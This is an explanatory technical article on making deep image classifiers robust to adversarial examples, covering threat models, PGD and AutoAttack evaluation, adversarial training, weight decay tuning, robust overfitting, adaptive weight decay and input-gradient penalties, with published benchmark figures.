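# Regularisation and architecture changes as ways to make deep networks robust

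## What adversarial inputs, regularisation and architecture are

Adversarial robustness is a trained model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to its input. Deep networks, the many-layered models behind image recognition, speech recognition and language software, mostly lack it unless their developers train for it. A classifier may label a photograph correctly and then, after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to see, give it a different label with high confidence. An input changed slightly and deliberately to make a model err is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) lists demonstrations from many fields, including a small sticker that made a self-driving car's software read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and small edits that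 got spam past a filter.

Developers can respond by filtering inputs before they reach the model, or by training the model on adversarial examples. They can also use regularisation, which is any penalty, constraint or training rule that steers a model towards simpler or smoother solutions. Another option is to change the architecture, which consists of the network's layers, their sizes and connections, and the functions they apply. Engineers developed most of these tools to make networks accurate and easy to train, and the tools may not make networks robust.

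### Threat models, budgets and accuracy

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and which changes they may make. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, separate white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model's weights and gradients, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most send queries and see the outputs. White-box access is more realistic than it sounds, because the best classifiers use well-known architectures, as Wang and colleagues point out, and an attacker without the weights can train a substitute model on the target model's outputs.

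The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make. The most common rule limits the change to each pixel value separately. If δ is the perturbation, then ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each red, green and blue value move up or down by at most 8. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set that budget for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Changes this small should leave the true label unchanged. The same researchers call robustness to them necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker might instead alter a picture's geometry or colours.

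Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A model can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10 (a standard image network with 28 layers, each 10 times the basic width) at 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. The top-ranked model, a much larger related network trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images, reaches 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, so it still fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack.

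The small gap between those two clean accuracies understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because it compares a large network trained with a great deal of extra data to a smaller one trained without it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture and found an average loss in clean accuracy of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet at the budgets above. These averages exclude models for which Bunzel had to use a related architecture as the reference.

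### Why good test results do not carry over

A network generalises, in the ordinary sense, if it does well on average on data held back from the same source as its training data. An attacker needs only one point within the budget that the network misclassifies. For a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, the budget allows any point in a box with 2 to the power 3,072 corners. Natural photographs almost never fall inside this box, so training or testing on them does not reveal whether it contains such a point.

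In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) measured how much worse a network can do on attacked inputs than on ordinary ones. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and let the attack change each pixel by up to 0.25 of the pixel range. People can still read digits changed this much because the originals are nearly pure black and white. The attack, called the fast gradient sign method, computes how the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full 0.25 in the direction that raises the loss. A maxout network, a type that gets fewer than 1% of ordinary test digits wrong, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

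Training with random noise gave little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained the network on digits with random changes as large as the attack's, it still got 86.2% of attacked digits wrong with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Averaging the votes of twelve networks gave an error rate of 91.1%. Training on attacked digits reduced it to 17.9%.

### Adversarial training and the attacks that measure it

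That last remedy is adversarial training: training on perturbed inputs that the developer computes afresh against the current model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows. Let θ stand for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average of L(θ, x, y) small. Adversarial training solves

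min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, to find the worst perturbation within the budget. The outer minimum is the developer's, to find weights for which even the worst perturbation does little harm. In practice the developer runs an attack on each batch of images, then updates the weights as if the attacked images were the training data. A classical result, Danskin's theorem, says that such an update lowers the worst-case loss provided that the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds exactly in a deep network, and Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments to show that the procedure works anyway.

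Their attack was projected gradient descent, or PGD, which starts at a random point inside the budget. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any pixel outside the permitted range to the nearest edge. To check whether this local search misses points with much higher loss, the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random positions around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. For CIFAR-10, they trained a network with 7 PGD steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. Robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack used to measure it, and a stronger attack can lower it.

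AutoAttack is the standard answer to that problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when the network is nearly certain of the right answer. They combined four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls; one uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that stays the same when all the network's output scores are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random with up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Of 49 published models without random components, all but one had lower robust accuracy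 under AutoAttack than their original papers reported, and the drop exceeded 10 points in 13 cases. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it can overestimate robustness. On RobustBench, the MeanSparse model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the model, and the lower score puts it in second place.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are a poor guide for finding adversarial examples, so that the model looks more robust to gradient-based attacks than it is. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attack that uses better gradients or none at all can find them. Such attacks later succeeded against several published defences.

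An attack can show that a model fails but cannot prove that it is robust, so robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the true figure. Croce and colleagues note that computing the true figure is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time) even for networks with a single layer. Certification gives a lower bound by proving, for some test inputs, that no change within the budget alters a correct answer. The share of inputs with such a proof is the certified accuracy. The two bounds may be far apart, especially if the developer did not train the network with certification in mind.

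### Regularisation

Most regularisation fits one formula. The developer minimises

(average of L(θ, x, y) over the training data) + λ R(θ)

where R is a penalty and λ (lambda), the regularisation strength, sets how much the penalty counts against the main loss. At λ = 0 the penalty has no effect. If λ is very large, the network satisfies the penalty and neglects the task.

Weight decay sets R to the sum of the squared weights, so each training step also shrinks the weights a little. Label smoothing changes the training targets. The correct class gets a target of, say, 90%, and the rest is spread over the other classes, which discourages extreme confidence. Dropout randomly switches off a share of the units at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any single one. Early stopping ends training once the error on held-out data stops improving. Dropout and early stopping have no explicit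 R, but the developer still has to choose their strength by setting the dropout rate or the stopping point.

All four are meant to improve accuracy on new, ordinary data. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that generic strategies such as dropout did not make their models significantly less vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Regularisation for robustness has a narrower aim, which Silva and Najafirad describe as keeping small variations of the input from changing the decision. Its penalty usually depends on the input as well as the weights. For example, the penalty may grow with how quickly the loss changes as the pixels change. Developers can combine either kind of regularisation with adversarial training by replacing L with the worst-case loss and keeping the penalty unchanged.

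### The parts of an architecture

Width is the number of units in a layer (in an image network, the number of channels), and depth is the number of layers. An activation function is a nonlinear function that the network applies to each unit's output between layers. ReLU, the common choice, replaces negative values with zero, so it has a kink at zero. GELU is similar but smooth. A normalisation layer rescales activations to a standard size, and batch normalisation does this using averages over the current batch of images. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, which lets the signal bypass the layer and makes very deep networks trainable. Attention, which is central to language models and some image models, builds a new description of each part of the input as a weighted mix of the others, with weights that depend on the input.

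Any of these can matter for robustness, and size clearly does. Three RobustBench entries come from a research project that trained networks of different sizes, adding 100 million synthetic images to the training data for each. An 18-layer network reached a robust accuracy of 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%. Mądry and colleagues suggested that size matters because a robust network must separate whole boxes around the data points, rather than just the points, and this may require a far more complicated boundary.

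### What an attacker can do to a linear model

A model with no hidden layers shows the mechanism exactly. Suppose that it sorts images into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, by the sign of the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value. Its margin on an image is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the answer is right. An attacker adds a perturbation δ in which no entry exceeds ε in size. The margin becomes

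m + y(w·δ)

and the attacker wants the second term as negative as possible. Each pixel contributes its own product, y times wᵢ times δᵢ, and the lowest value that this product can take is −ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker gets by moving the pixel the full distance ε against the sign of its weight. Summing over the pixels gives the worst case:

m − ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights.

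A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, which gives 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01, the L1 norm is 30.72, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 cuts the margin by 30.72 × 8/255, or 0.96. If the model turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, that cut lowers its confidence in an answer from 72% to 50%. Random noise of plus or minus 8/255 per input would typically shift the score by only about 0.017, because most of the contributions cancel. By choosing the signs, the attacker shifts the score about 55 times as far with changes of the same size.

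The damage also grows with the number of inputs, even though the change to each pixel becomes no more visible. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With weights of the same size and half the budget, the cut would be 23.6. Goodfellow and colleagues used this effect to explain adversarial examples, and they demonstrated it on a logistic regression model that told threes from sevens. An attack with a budget of 0.25 raised the model's error from 1.6% to 99%.

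Weight decay, in its usual form, does not act directly on the quantity that the attacker exploits. It shrinks the sum of the squared weights. A model that put all its weight on a single pixel could have the same sum of squares as the example above and lose only 0.017 of margin, where the example loses 0.96. An L1 penalty is closer to the mark, though still different from adversarial training. For logistic regression, the adversarial training loss works out as

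log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

with the L1 norm inside the loss. Once the margin m is large, the whole expression is close to zero and the pressure on the weights fades. A penalty λ‖w‖₁ added outside the loss keeps pressing however good the margin is.

### From linear models to deep networks

The Lipschitz constant carries the idea over to functions that are not linear. For a function f, it is the smallest number K such that

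|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. In words, it is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. Its value depends on how one measures the change. For the linear model, with changes measured by the largest pixel, K is the L1 norm of the weights, 30.72 in the example. For a deep network, let f be the gap between the score of the correct class and the score of a rival. If the gap at some image is larger than Kε for every rival, no perturbation within the budget can change the label. Computing K exactly is out of reach for most deep networks, so researchers work with upper bounds.

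A network's Lipschitz constant describes its steepest slope anywhere, including in regions far from any photograph. The gradient describes the slope at a single input. For a very small budget ε, the attacker can raise the loss at x by about ε times the L1 norm of the gradient with respect to the pixels, just as in the linear case. A network with ReLU activations consists of many linear pieces joined at kinks, so it is possible to measure how far this approximation holds. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the pieces between images and their adversarial versions. It found that the two lay on different pieces and that the network bent more along the attack direction than along a random one. The gradient at the clean image therefore gives only a rough estimate of how much an attack that uses the full budget can raise the loss.

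### Choosing the strength and foreseeing the effect

In the linear model, the attack budget determines the penalty in the loss, but there is no such rule for choosing λ in a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on the first layer of their maxout networks and found that a coefficient of 0.0025 was already too large, with training stuck at more than 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no regularisation benefit. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.25, a hundred times that coefficient, gave good results on the same kind of network. Their explanation was that the penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do in a network with several layers and classes, by an amount nobody can know in advance.

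The developer is left to try several values, which takes a lot of computation. Seven steps of PGD require seven gradient computations before each weight update, so adversarial training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The developer must also track the error on attacked held-out data. Goodfellow and colleagues had to use it to decide when to stop training, because it was still changing when the error on clean held-out data had levelled off.

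The effects of design changes are no easier to predict. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks which learned a task well under ordinary training could, under PGD training, give every image the same label. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a remedy based on the linear explanation, building networks from less linear parts. They used radial basis function units, which respond only near a particular point. A shallow network of these units misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. They then tried deeper networks with these and related units, but every one that was nonlinear enough to resist perturbation ended with a high error on its training set.

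## Weight decay in adversarial training

In adversarial training, a modest change in the strength of weight decay can change robust accuracy by several percentage points, which is as much as many new defences improve it. This is surprising because weight decay shrinks the sum of the squared weights, which is only loosely related to the damage an attacker can do, even in a linear model.

### The penalty and the update step

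A developer who combines weight decay with adversarial training minimises

(average worst-case loss) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The factor of one half makes the gradient of the penalty simply λw. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, then the weights after step t are

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ) − ηλwₜ = (1 − ηλ)wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

Each step multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one and then applies the usual correction from the loss.

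Two weight decay strengths that both look negligible can shrink the weights by quite different amounts over training. With the common settings η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step shrinks the weights by only 0.005%, but the shrinkage accumulates. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass through them (an epoch) takes 391 steps with batches of 128. After 100 epochs at this learning rate, a weight that received no gradient from the loss would have shrunk to 14% of its starting size with λ = 0.0005, and to 46% with λ = 0.0002.

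### Robust overfitting

Developers usually run ordinary training for as long as they can, because accuracy on test data rarely gets worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that long adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy on test data, a decline called robust overfitting. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and then fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Clean accuracy meanwhile rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so a developer who tracked only clean accuracy would have missed the decline.

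The same decline appeared on CIFAR-100, on ImageNet and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. On ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a publicly released robust model. Its robust accuracy peaked at 37.3% and later averaged 14.5%, although the final results varied widely from epoch to epoch. Lowering the learning rate gradually did not help, because it made the decline smoother but also lowered the peak robust accuracy. Wider networks were more robust overall, but they too lost accuracy between their peak and the end of training.

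The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best on attacked held-out images. Rice and colleagues found that 1,000 such images were enough. An 18-layer network chosen this way had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the version that scored highest on that set.

Some of the apparent recent progress in adversarial training also came from early stopping. TRADES, a form of adversarial training with its own penalty, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, well above the usual figures for plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES, its robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and fell to 49.4% by the end, so the published result depended on stopping soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Plain PGD training reached 57.7% when they stopped it at its best point and tested it with the same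 attack on the same architecture. They chose that point using the test images, which inflates the result, but their experiment with 1,000 held-out images suggests that the effect is small.

### Other regularisers compared with early stopping

If overfitting is the problem, the standard remedies for it should help. Rice and colleagues tried five of them on the 18-layer network, tuning the strength of those that had an adjustable one. Two of them, weight decay and an L1 penalty, penalise large weights. Cutout hides a random square of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The fifth, semi-supervised learning, added 500,000 images that an ordinary classifier had labelled.

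| Method | Robust accuracy at the end of training (%) | Highest robust accuracy during training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.1 | 53.3 |
| L1 penalty | 47.0 | 51.4 |
| Weight decay | 44.8 | 53.6 |
| Cutout | 51.2 | 53.3 |
| Mixup | 50.9 | 53.7 |
| Semi-supervised learning | 52.9 | 59.8 |

No method matched early stopping when training ran to the end. Weight decay did worst, even at the best strength in the sweep (which the paper gives as 0.005 in one place and 0.05 in another). Weak penalties left the overfitting in place, and penalties strong enough to remove it kept the network from fitting the data at all. Combining early stopping with weight decay or mixup raised robust accuracy by less than half a point over the 53.3% from early stopping alone. Only the extra images raised the peak substantially, to 59.8%, but robust accuracy then swung so much between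 epochs that the developer still had to choose when to stop.

### How much the strength matters

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, by Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), shows that weight decay matters even with early stopping. They had noticed that plain PGD training by Rice and colleagues produced much more robust models than the original version by Mądry and colleagues, even without early stopping. To find out why, they compared the training settings of 21 papers on adversarial training for CIFAR-10. Four papers used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256.

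Pang and colleagues then trained a WideResNet-34-10 with PGD at each of the three weight decay values, keeping all other settings the same. Against 10 steps of PGD, robust accuracy was 49.45% at 0.0001, 52.08% at 0.0002 and 56.60% at 0.0005. Under AutoAttack, it was 46.43%, 48.72% and 52.19%. The difference between the weakest and strongest decay was 7.2 points under PGD and 5.8 under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues call such values "slightly different", which is fair by the standards of the field, though the largest is five times the smallest. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points throughout, so choosing weight decay by its effect on clean accuracy, as is usual, would not have identified the best value for robustness.

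All these figures come from the best epoch of each run, so the gains are in addition to those from early stopping. Networks with weaker decay learned faster at first and began to overfit sooner. Overfitting doesn't fully explain the gains, because a decay of 0.0005 still gave the best robust accuracy when the researchers lowered the learning rate before overfitting began. In their plots, the decision boundary lies further from the images when the decay is stronger.

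Most other adjustments mattered less. On the same network, label smoothing added at most 0.8 points under AutoAttack. On a smaller, 18-layer network, raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training made almost no difference, but replacing the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) with Adam, a popular alternative, lowered the score by 4.5 points.

The earlier sweep by Rice and colleagues missed this sensitivity because it was too coarse. It tested five strengths, starting at 0.0005 and increasing tenfold each time. It showed that stronger decay could not replace early stopping, but it left out the smaller values that over half of the 21 papers used.

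### Why this confounds comparisons between defences

TRADES was one of the methods that used a weight decay of 0.0002. When Pang and colleagues retrained it at 0.0005, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 3.8 points in the best case, from 50.59% to 54.39% on a WideResNet-34-20. In their other paired runs, it rose by between 2 and 3 points. The retrained models outperformed the best models on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time, with no change to the method itself.

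Pang and colleagues also show that weight decay can reverse a ranking. On the WideResNet-34-10, PGD training with a decay of 0.0005 has a robust accuracy of 52.19% under AutoAttack, 1.3 points higher than the 50.94% of TRADES with its original decay of 0.0002. When both methods use the same decay, TRADES leads by 2.2 points at 0.0002 and by 1.6 points at 0.0005. Rice and colleagues made a similarly mismatched comparison when they found that early stopping lets plain PGD training match TRADES, because they used a decay of 0.0005 for PGD training. Pang and colleagues therefore credit part of that strong result to the training settings.

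Nobody can correct published figures for differences in weight decay afterwards, because the size of the effect depends on the training method. For two forms of adversarial training that need less compute, the same increase in weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added only 1.1 and 1.4 points.

Using the same weight decay for every method is an improvement, but it does not guarantee a fair comparison. When Pang and colleagues compared activation functions on an 18-layer network, ELU, CELU, SELU and tanh did much worse with a weight decay of 0.0005, so they used 0.00005 for those four. ReLU, still at 0.0005, scored 53.58%, while the other four scored between 49.12% and 52.08%. ReLU's lead would have been larger if they had used one value for all the functions, but it would have partly reflected the weight decay. Even the adjusted comparison is fair only if each value is close to the best for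 its function. Pang and colleagues also warn that their conclusions may not apply to datasets other than CIFAR-10.

The risk is easy to see in research on architectures. In *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built DS-Net, which passes its input through four kinds of building block in parallel and learns how much weight to give each. They trained a 21-million-parameter version on CIFAR-10 at five strengths of weight decay. The robust accuracies below are against 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

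| Weight decay | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 48.28 | 82.50 |
| 0.0004 | 49.69 | 85.00 |
| 0.0005 | 54.14 | 85.39 |
| 0.0006 | 52.67 | 84.06 |
| 0.0007 | 49.69 | 83.75 |

The best weight decay, 0.0005, was the one Du and colleagues used in their main experiments. There, DS-Net scored 54.14%, 1.5 points ahead of the strongest competing architecture (52.61%). Reducing the decay to 0.0004 lowers DS-Net's score by 4.5 points, nearly three times that lead, and would have put it behind several of its competitors. The sweep covers only DS-Net, so it is unclear whether a different value would have improved the other networks too.

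### Adaptive weight decay

Another weakness of a fixed λ is that the balance between the penalty and the loss shifts during training. The penalty's pull on the weights depends on their size, whereas the loss's pull depends on how badly the network is currently doing. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and found that the loss dominated at small values of λ, so the network overfitted, while the penalty dominated at large values, so the network could not fit even the training data. The best fixed value they found, 0.00089, still left some robust overfitting.

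Their method recalculates λ at every step so that the two forces keep a constant ratio:

λₜ = λ_awd · ‖∇L(wₜ)‖ / ‖wₜ‖

Here ‖∇L(wₜ)‖ is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, ‖wₜ‖ is the length of the weight vector, and λ_awd is a ratio that the developer chooses once. Substituting λₜ into the update step gives a decay part of length ηλₜ‖wₜ‖, which equals λ_awd times the length of the gradient part. With λ_awd = 0.022, the decay part is always 2.2% as long as the gradient part. In practice the algorithm smooths λₜ slightly between steps and treats it as a constant when computing gradients, so the extra computation is negligible.

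The effective penalty is (λ_awd/2)‖w‖‖∇L‖. It weakens when the gradient is small, instead of continuing to shrink the weights of a network that already fits well. It strengthens when the gradient is large, which Ghiasi and colleagues argue keeps training out of steep, narrow minima where the network would overfit early.

They tested the method on six datasets and tuned both kinds of decay separately on each, trying up to twice as many values for the fixed kind. They used a WideResNet-28-10 for the first three datasets in the table and a ResNet-18 for the last three. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

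| Dataset | Best fixed λ | Robust accuracy, fixed (%) | Best λ_awd | Robust accuracy, adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00089 | 45.19 | 0.022 | 50.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 22.53 | 0.022 | 27.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.00211 | 16.73 | 0.01714 | 19.74 |
| SVHN | 0.0000005 | 44.16 | 0.02378 | 47.10 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.00089 | 78.73 | 0.01414 | 79.24 |
| Flowers | 0.005 | 32.35 | 0.06727 | 39.22 |

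The gain on CIFAR-10 was 4.8 points, and clean accuracy rose too, from 84.31% to 87.08%. The size of that gain warrants some caution because the baseline is low. Pang and colleagues reached 52.19% under AutoAttack with an ordinary fixed decay of 0.0005. Their network was deeper, and they lowered the learning rate in sudden steps, while Ghiasi and colleagues lowered it gradually along a cosine curve. Rice and colleagues had found that gradual schedules, including this one, reach a lower peak robustness than a sudden cut. Part of the gain from adaptive decay may therefore come from compensating for a schedule that works poorly with fixed decay.

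The developer still has to choose a number, λ_awd instead of λ, and the researchers chose it separately for each dataset. But λ_awd is much easier to guess than a fixed λ. With the same ResNet-18, the best fixed λ was practically zero on house numbers and 10,000 times larger on Flowers, a collection of flower photographs. The best λ_awd varied by a factor of less than five across all six datasets, and by less than two without Flowers.

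The same adaptive setting also worked with a different optimiser. On CIFAR-100, Ghiasi and colleagues switched to ASAM, which is designed to find flat regions of the loss. Robust accuracy was 22.55% with the old fixed decay of 0.0005 and 26.38% with 0.00281, a better value found by a new search. Adaptive decay reached 29.54% with the same λ_awd of 0.022 as before. A developer with a new dataset or optimiser could reasonably start with λ_awd at about 0.02 and try a few values nearby, whereas no comparable starting point exists for a fixed λ.

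### Different effects in different architectures

Recent work on ordinary training suggests one reason why a weight decay strength that suits one architecture may be wrong for another. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) studied how weight decay affects sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves, as the weights change, in the direction where it curves most. They compared convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and include the ResNets above, with fully connected networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They trained both on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and ran no adversarial attacks, so their results describe how training proceeds, not how robust the networks are.

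Sharpness normally rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then oscillates around that level. This limit exists because a gradient step in a valley with curvature S multiplies the distance to the bottom by 1 − ηS, so once S exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. Weight decay with coefficient λ adds λ to the curvature, so simple theory predicts that sharpness will settle at 2/η − λ, only slightly lower than without weight decay.

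Weight decay slowed the initial rise in sharpness in both the convolutional and the fully connected networks. In the convolutional networks, sharpness still settled near 2/η, but weight decay damped its oscillations. In the fully connected networks, weight decay above a critical strength lowered the level at which sharpness settled. With η and λ both at 0.02, the predicted sharpness was 99.98, but the measured sharpness was about 80.

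Saether and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction in which weight decay moves the weights. It always moves them straight towards zero, which may also reduce sharpness, depending on where the weights lie. The size of this effect is λ times the inner product of the weight vector and the direction in which sharpness grows fastest. Before sharpness reached 2/η in the fully connected network, the inner product had grown large enough for weight decay to cancel the force driving sharpness up. In the convolutional network, the inner product stayed too small for that throughout the rise in sharpness.

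## Penalising the input gradient, and the role of the activation function

Weight decay keeps a network's weights small, but the network can still respond sharply to small changes in its input. A developer can instead penalise this sensitivity directly, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The method is about 25 years older than PGD training, and for a long time it seemed clearly inferior. In 2024, experiments on ImageNet showed that it came close to adversarial training when the network had a smooth activation function, but failed badly with ReLU under the same settings.

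### From the attack budget to a penalty

Close to an image x, the loss is approximately a linear function of the perturbation δ:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker's best move is the same as in the linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights, which gives

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

Minimising the right-hand side approximates adversarial training without running an attack. The budget ε multiplies the penalty, which gives it a suggested strength that weight decay lacks.

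### Double backpropagation

Training with this penalty requires the derivative of a derivative, because the weight updates depend on how the input gradient changes with the weights. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, added a term based on input derivatives to the training loss. They wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, reasoning that small changes in an input should not change the output.

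Ordinary backpropagation first runs a forward pass to compute the network's output and the loss. A backward pass then carries the gradient from the loss towards the input. At each layer, it multiplies the gradient by the layer's weights and by φ′, the slope of the activation function at the value each unit received. Double backpropagation continues the backward pass to the pixels, which gives ∇ₓL, and computes the penalty from that gradient.

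The weights affect the penalty by multiplying the signal in the backward pass and by setting each unit's input in the forward pass, which determines its slope φ′. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) treats the two passes as one network of twice the depth. Backpropagation through this longer network goes back through the original backward pass and then through the original forward pass. Because the longer network contains the slopes φ′, its derivatives contain φ″, the rate at which the slope changes. For ReLU, φ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist.

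Etmann calculates that a network with n layers needs 2n − 1 of the most compute-intensive layer operations per training step without a penalty, and 4n − 1 with a penalty on the gradient of the loss. Penalising the whole Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output score with respect to every input, takes far more computation. The usual version adds up the squares of all the entries and needs a separate double backpropagation for each class, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Etmann found a shortcut that saves about a third of the operations, but it works only for ReLU and other activation functions made of straight pieces.

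Ross and Doshi-Velez adopted input-gradient penalties in 2017 to make networks more robust and easier to interpret. In 2019, Finlay and Oberman replaced the exact derivative with a discrete approximation to reduce the computation the penalty needs on large networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, cite seven such attempts and report that none was competitive with adversarial training on ImageNet. Some of the earlier researchers had suspected that ReLU's kink was a problem but had not measured how much it mattered.

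### Close to adversarial training on ImageNet

Rather than devise a new penalty, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the simplest existing one on a newer network. They chose the base-size Swin Transformer (Swin-B), which applies attention within small windows of the image and uses GELU. Their objective was

0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225. The factor σ is there because image networks usually receive normalised pixels, which the developer has divided by their standard deviation. A change of ε in the original pixels is therefore a change of ε/σ, or about 0.070, in the numbers that reach the network.

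Training started from a network already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way and ran for 100 epochs. The comparison network had the same starting point but was trained adversarially with three PGD steps, using the best published recipe at the time. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at three budgets.

| Training of Swin-B | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust, 1/255 (%) | Robust, 2/255 (%) | Robust, 4/255 (%) | Seconds per batch |
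|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

At the standard budget, the penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy with 63% of its computation per batch, without training on attacked images. The gap almost disappeared at smaller budgets, though adversarial training might have done better there if the researchers had also trained it with a smaller budget. The gap widened at larger budgets but stayed below 10 points up to 32/255 under 100 steps of PGD.

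A penalty that flattens gradients could easily cause gradient masking, so these figures need more scrutiny. One of AutoAttack's four attacks uses no gradients, which gives some protection. The researchers also computed perturbations on the adversarially trained network and applied them to the penalised one. The penalised network classified 63.59% of those images correctly, against about 54% when the same attack used the penalised network's own gradients. If those gradients had been misleading, the transferred perturbations would probably have caused more errors. Doubling the iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks changed the result by only 0.02 points.

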